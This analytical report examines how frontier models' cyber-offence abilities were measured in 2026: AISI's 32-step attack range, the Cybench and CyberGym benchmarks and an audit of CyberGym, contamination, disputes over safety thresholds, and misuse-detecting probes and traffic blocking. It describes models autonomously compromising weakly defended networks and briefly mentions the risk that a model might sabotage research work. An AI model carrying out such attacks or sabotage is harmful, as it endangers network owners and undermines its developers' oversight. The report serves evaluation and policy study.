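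In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps and never finished it. The newer Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If CAISI's "tens of millions" of tokens was a total, its whole assessment used fewer tokens than AISI allowed for one attempt.

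AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same range and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported the result for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
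| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 might have finished the attack occasionally if AISI had run more than ten attempts, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The later steps may also be harder than the earlier ones, so an average of 16 steps may amount to less than half the work.

AISI also found that the models kept making progress as they used more tokens, and it expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI researchers, examines this effect across seven benchmarks and concludes that a score at one fixed budget can understate what a model can do, more so for newer models, which tend to make better use of a large budget. The average of 16 steps is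 therefore best read as what Opus 4.6 achieved with AISI's budget and harness, not as its limit.

Other features of the range made the attack easier than a real one. AISI gave the models access to the network and told them to attack it. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The designers had also built in a path to the goal, which a real network may not have. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The conclusion for Opus 4.6 has to be weaker, because it never finished the attack. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate, so there is no measured human result to compare with the 16 steps.

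*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an independent study, tested Opus 4.6 on other ranges, using it for both an attacking and a defending agent. In one exercise, based on a technology company's network of about 20 machines, the attacker took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, needing 4 hours and 11 minutes in the better of two sessions. The network had serious weaknesses, including default passwords and passwords reused between services, so the result fits AISI's view that the model is dangerous to poorly protected networks. It doesn't replicate AISI's score, because the network, the harness and the measure of success were all different.

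## Whether the benchmarks were exhausted and what follows for safety policy

Cybench was saturated in February 2026 by any ordinary definition, since Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks that a better model could score only slightly higher. CyberGym could still measure improvement, because a third of its tasks remained unsolved and later models solved many of them.

Anthropic seems to have used "saturated" more loosely. Elsewhere in the same card, it applies the word to its automated tests of AI research ability, including a suite on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, just above the 0.60 below which the company felt confident ruling out a dangerous level of ability. "Saturated" there means that the model scored too high for Anthropic to rule out danger confidently from the test. The 66% on CyberGym might count as saturation in that sense too, although the RSP had no cyber threshold from which to derive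 a cutoff. But this looser meaning doesn't support Anthropic's stronger claim that current benchmarks could no longer track progress. A test that can't rule out danger can still rank models well, as CyberGym did for months afterwards.

### An outside audit of CyberGym

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on all 1,507 tasks. It passed 1,286 of them (85.3%), about 280 more than Opus 4.6 reproduced. GLM-5.3 worked in Claude Code at maximum effort, with four hours per task and no token limit, and could test any number of inputs before choosing a final one. Anthropic had used default effort without extended thinking, so the gap reflects more than the models' abilities. Still, the result shows that CyberGym had at least 19 points of room above Opus 4.6's score.

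Ding and Wu mainly wanted to know whether a pass means that the agent reproduced the right bug. For each task, they took the defect behind the stored crash report as the intended target and checked whether the description, the patch and the supposedly fixed version agreed with it. A language model, deepseek-flash, assessed every task in two separate rounds, which agreed on 1,400 tasks. Two experts independently reviewed each of the other 107, and a third settled their disagreements. In total, 338 tasks (22.4%) have inconsistent materials.

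| What the audit found | Tasks | GLM-5.3's pass rate | Pass rate if the PoC must hit the intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| The fixed version still has a bug that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and patch both point to another bug | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
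| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

In the 205 tasks in the second row, a correct answer can fail the differential pass, because an input that triggers the intended bug may also crash the fixed version. In 178 of these tasks, the cause is an incomplete fix. Wang and colleagues had caught 18 incomplete fixes and replaced the affected versions, so their checks apparently missed many more. However, most of the audit's labels come from reading source code, and Ding and Wu ran only some of the cases. In the 110 tasks in the third row, an agent that follows the description will look for the wrong bug.

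The last column comes from a second check of the inputs GLM-5.3 submitted. Ding and Wu counted a passing input as a hit if it caused the same type of crash as the reference, in the same three innermost functions. For nearly all the others, deepseek-flash traced the cause in the source code. Of the 1,286 passes, 89 triggered a different defect and 10 had too little evidence for a verdict. Removing all 99 gives the stricter rate of 78.8%.

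In one of the 89, the intended bug in the font library HarfBuzz involved a particular kind of table in a font file. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed the program through a flaw elsewhere in the code, which the developers happened to fix between the two versions.

Whether to subtract passes that miss the intended bug depends on what the score is for. They are errors if CyberGym is meant to test how well an agent reproduces a given report. But they offer little reassurance about dangerous ability, because the model still found a way to crash real software. Ding and Wu also point out that the agent never sees the crash report, so an input that fits the description can be a reasonable answer. CyberGym also wrongly failed 20 of GLM-5.3's inputs, which triggered the intended bug but scored nothing because the fixed version crashed as well.

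The audit covers one run of one model, and nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which bug each input triggered. The same language model did both rounds, so it could have made the same mistake twice. Reviewers who could not see the original labels rechecked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the rounds had agreed, and they overturned two, both false alarms. They found no error among 40 tasks labelled consistent, but the sample is so small that up to about 7.5% of that group could still have hidden faults.

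It is tempting to subtract 22.4% from 100% and conclude that no model can score above 77.6%. GLM-5.3 has already done so, because it passed 234 of the 338 inconsistent tasks. A better estimate supposes a model that solves every task without a known fault and does as well as GLM-5.3 on the rest:

(1,169 + 234) / 1,507 ≈ 93%

Under the stricter rule, GLM-5.3 had 178 hits among the inconsistent tasks, and the same calculation gives 89%. Both figures are rough, since a stronger model might pass more of the faulty tasks and some of the remaining tasks may also be faulty. On the first estimate, Opus 4.6 was about 26 points below the practical ceiling and GLM-5.3 about 8 points below it. CyberGym was therefore far from saturated when Anthropic made its claim, but it is now approaching saturation.

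### Contamination

A benchmark can also become less useful because models have seen the answers. The tasks in both benchmarks predate May 2025, when Opus 4.6's web training data ends, so that data could include answers to any of them.

Wang and colleagues checked four earlier models for memorisation by comparing their scores on vulnerabilities from before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older vulnerabilities and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, scored 7.7% and 8.0%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.4% and 2.8%. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on the older ones and only 5.6% on the newer ones, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The newer groups had only 88 to 142 tasks, too few to detect a modest effect. Wang and colleagues also argued that models which had memorised the answers would not score so low. That argument was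 sensible when the best score was about 20%, but it does not apply to a score of 66% or 85%.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark by a team that includes several of CyberGym's creators. The paper, which also gives Opus 4.5's cutoff as May 2025, reports that the model succeeded on 19.4% of older vulnerabilities and 18.8% of newer ones. Without a spending limit, it scored 34.2% and 34.8%. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, though again the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison did not include Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 result makes it less likely that memory explains much of Opus 4.6's score, since the two models are closely related and have the same cutoff. However, the result comes from a different task, in which the agent has no description that could help it recall the vulnerability.

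Memorisation is harder to rule out for Cybench, because CTF players commonly publish their solutions. But whether a model reaches a near-maximum score by memorising the challenges or by solving them, the benchmark has no room left to measure the next model.

### The dispute over thresholds

Critics of the card drew a harsher conclusion from the scores than Anthropic did. They argued that the model's abilities had exceeded what the company's tests could measure in a field where the RSP had no threshold, so Anthropic alone decided how to respond, if at all. This argument would hold even if CyberGym scores could still rise by another 26 points.

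Anthropic's handling of AI research in the same card shows what a threshold can add. For AI research, the RSP did have a threshold, which a model would reach once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Five of them at first answered that the model could already replace such a researcher, or probably could within three months given better tools. Anthropic followed up with all five and reported that each had either meant an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection, which brought the final count to zero out of 16.

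Critics found this unconvincing, with some reason. Going back to the respondents who gave the worrying answer can only make a survey's result more reassuring. Respondents were also asked whether replacement was more likely than not, but ruling out a danger requires showing that it is improbable. The threshold still had an effect. Because Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached it, the company prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work and on the safeguards against this. Anthropic had lost the same kind of evidence in cybersecurity, but the RSP required nothing comparable there.

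Anthropic says that cyber capabilities call for ongoing assessment instead of a fixed threshold. One argument for this is that defenders need the same skills as attackers, so a rule that held back a model for being good at finding bugs would also keep it from the people who fix them. Fortune (2026) reports that Logan Graham of Anthropic described the field to Axios as a competition between offence and defence, and said the company wants defenders to get the tools first.

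The card also mentions two cases of misuse that Anthropic had already disrupted: extortion by criminals using AI models, and a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that the company attributes to a state-sponsored group. Both came before Opus 4.6, so a threshold set at that model's level would have come too late to prevent them. A critic could reply that this is why Anthropic should have set one earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that it could reconsider its assessments and safeguards as threats change.

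### Probes and blocking

Besides promising harder evaluations, Anthropic introduced new safeguards with Opus 4.6. The main ones are probes, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes a response and flag signs of misuse. Cyber Security News, a trade site, counted six new cyber probes. Anthropic also said it might block traffic in real time if it judged the traffic malicious. Fortune describes blocking as part of an expansion already under way, but SC Media and Axios present it as a possibility. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures would cause friction for legitimate researchers and some defensive work.

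A probe can detect criminal use whatever the model's score on CyberGym, so it is useful even when nobody knows exactly how capable the model is. But it doesn't measure that capability, so Anthropic can't use it to decide whether the next model needs stronger protection. Its value also depends on the share of attacks it misses and the share of honest security work it flags. The second is particularly hard to keep low because a defender who asks for a PoC to confirm a bug may write much the same request as an attacker.

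OpenAI handled a similar situation differently on the same day, 5 February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the new coding model as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution, under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. It was the first OpenAI launch to be treated this way. A company with a defined level can act on uncertainty by assuming that a model has reached the level until it can show otherwise. Anthropic did much the same for AI research but had no cyber level to assume. The contrast has limits, since OpenAI also judges its own models against its own definitions, and both companies released their models that day.

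### Whether the scores predict real attacks

Some of the strongest doubts about these benchmarks come from researchers who build them. Wang and colleagues write that CTFs often miss real-world complexity because their designers create idealised settings. CTF challenges are built to have a solution, and players know this. An attacker working on real software has no such assurance and may spend days on code that contains nothing useful.

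Shi and colleagues make a related complaint about CyberGym and similar benchmarks. Security engineers work inside a full build environment, where they can change and recompile the program, but most benchmarks give the agent read-only code and a few limited tools. Most also test one stage of the work in isolation. A model that reproduces bugs well from descriptions may be poor at finding them, and doing either well doesn't show that it can repair them. These faults are real, though both teams had a reason to stress them because each was introducing its own benchmark.

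The first objection suggests that the scores overstate the danger, while the second could mean that they overstate or understate it. Restricted tools may hide what a model could do in a proper working environment. The Firefox work is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' use of CyberGym as a proxy for real-world ability, because a crash-based score cannot measure the gap between finding a bug and exploiting it.

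### Harder replacements

CyberGym-E2E combines the stages in one task, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The agent receives the code and a working build environment, but no description of a bug. It must find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it, and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's existing tests. A separate patch-only task supplies the triggering input and the crash log. Shi and colleagues gave each model 90 minutes and $10 per task, and also ran Opus 4.6 without the spending cap because it costs more per token than the others.

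| Model | Patch-only task | Triggers a crash | Also patches it and passes the tests | Patch also fixes the recorded bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Opus 4.6, no spending cap | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |

Finding bugs was harder for Opus 4.6 than patching them, since it produced an acceptable patch about 95% of the time once it had triggered a crash. Removing the spending cap raised its full success rate from 37.9% to 62.6%, so a government or company that relied on the capped score would badly underestimate what a well-funded user could do.

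The 66.3% in the second row resembles Opus 4.6's CyberGym score only by coincidence. CyberGym required the model to reproduce a particular bug from a description, whereas this benchmark accepts any bug, and agents often find a different one from the bug on record. Ding and Wu treat such mismatches as a problem in CyberGym, where the bug found should be the one described. Shi and colleagues count both outcomes as successes and use the last column to distinguish them. This is sensible for measuring discovery, but it may also make the benchmark saturate sooner, because an agent needs to find only one of the several bugs that a large project may contain.

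CyberGym-E2E shares some of its predecessor's limits. It covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++, draws partly on the same data and does not include exploitation. Shi and colleagues also found a few patches that passed even though they stopped the crash without fixing the underlying fault.

The UK AI Security Institute takes another approach, measuring cyber time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Because it is expressed in minutes or hours, it can keep rising where a percentage would stop at 100. It is also more meaningful to policymakers than the share of puzzles solved. But evaluators still need tasks longer than the model's horizon, and they have to find out how long people take to complete them. Once a model completes the longest tasks in the set, the measured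 horizon is only a lower bound, which is the same problem Anthropic had with Cybench.

### What Anthropic did next

In February, Anthropic stated that current benchmarks could no longer track progress. In March it reported the Firefox exploit evaluation, which measures a skill that Cybench and CyberGym largely leave out. By May it had dropped Cybench from the cyber evaluations in its system cards, but it kept CyberGym, which is hard to reconcile with the February statement.

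Anthropic's safeguards also became stricter. In February, it had raised blocking as a possibility. By May the blocking was evidently substantial, since safeguards cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score to 1.0%. Reproducing a known bug is routine defensive work, so the score suggests that the safeguards hindered legitimate researchers, as Anthropic had predicted.

The largest change was that Anthropic restricted access to its most capable model. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it released the model only to a group that included operators of critical infrastructure, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, with no human help after the first prompt.
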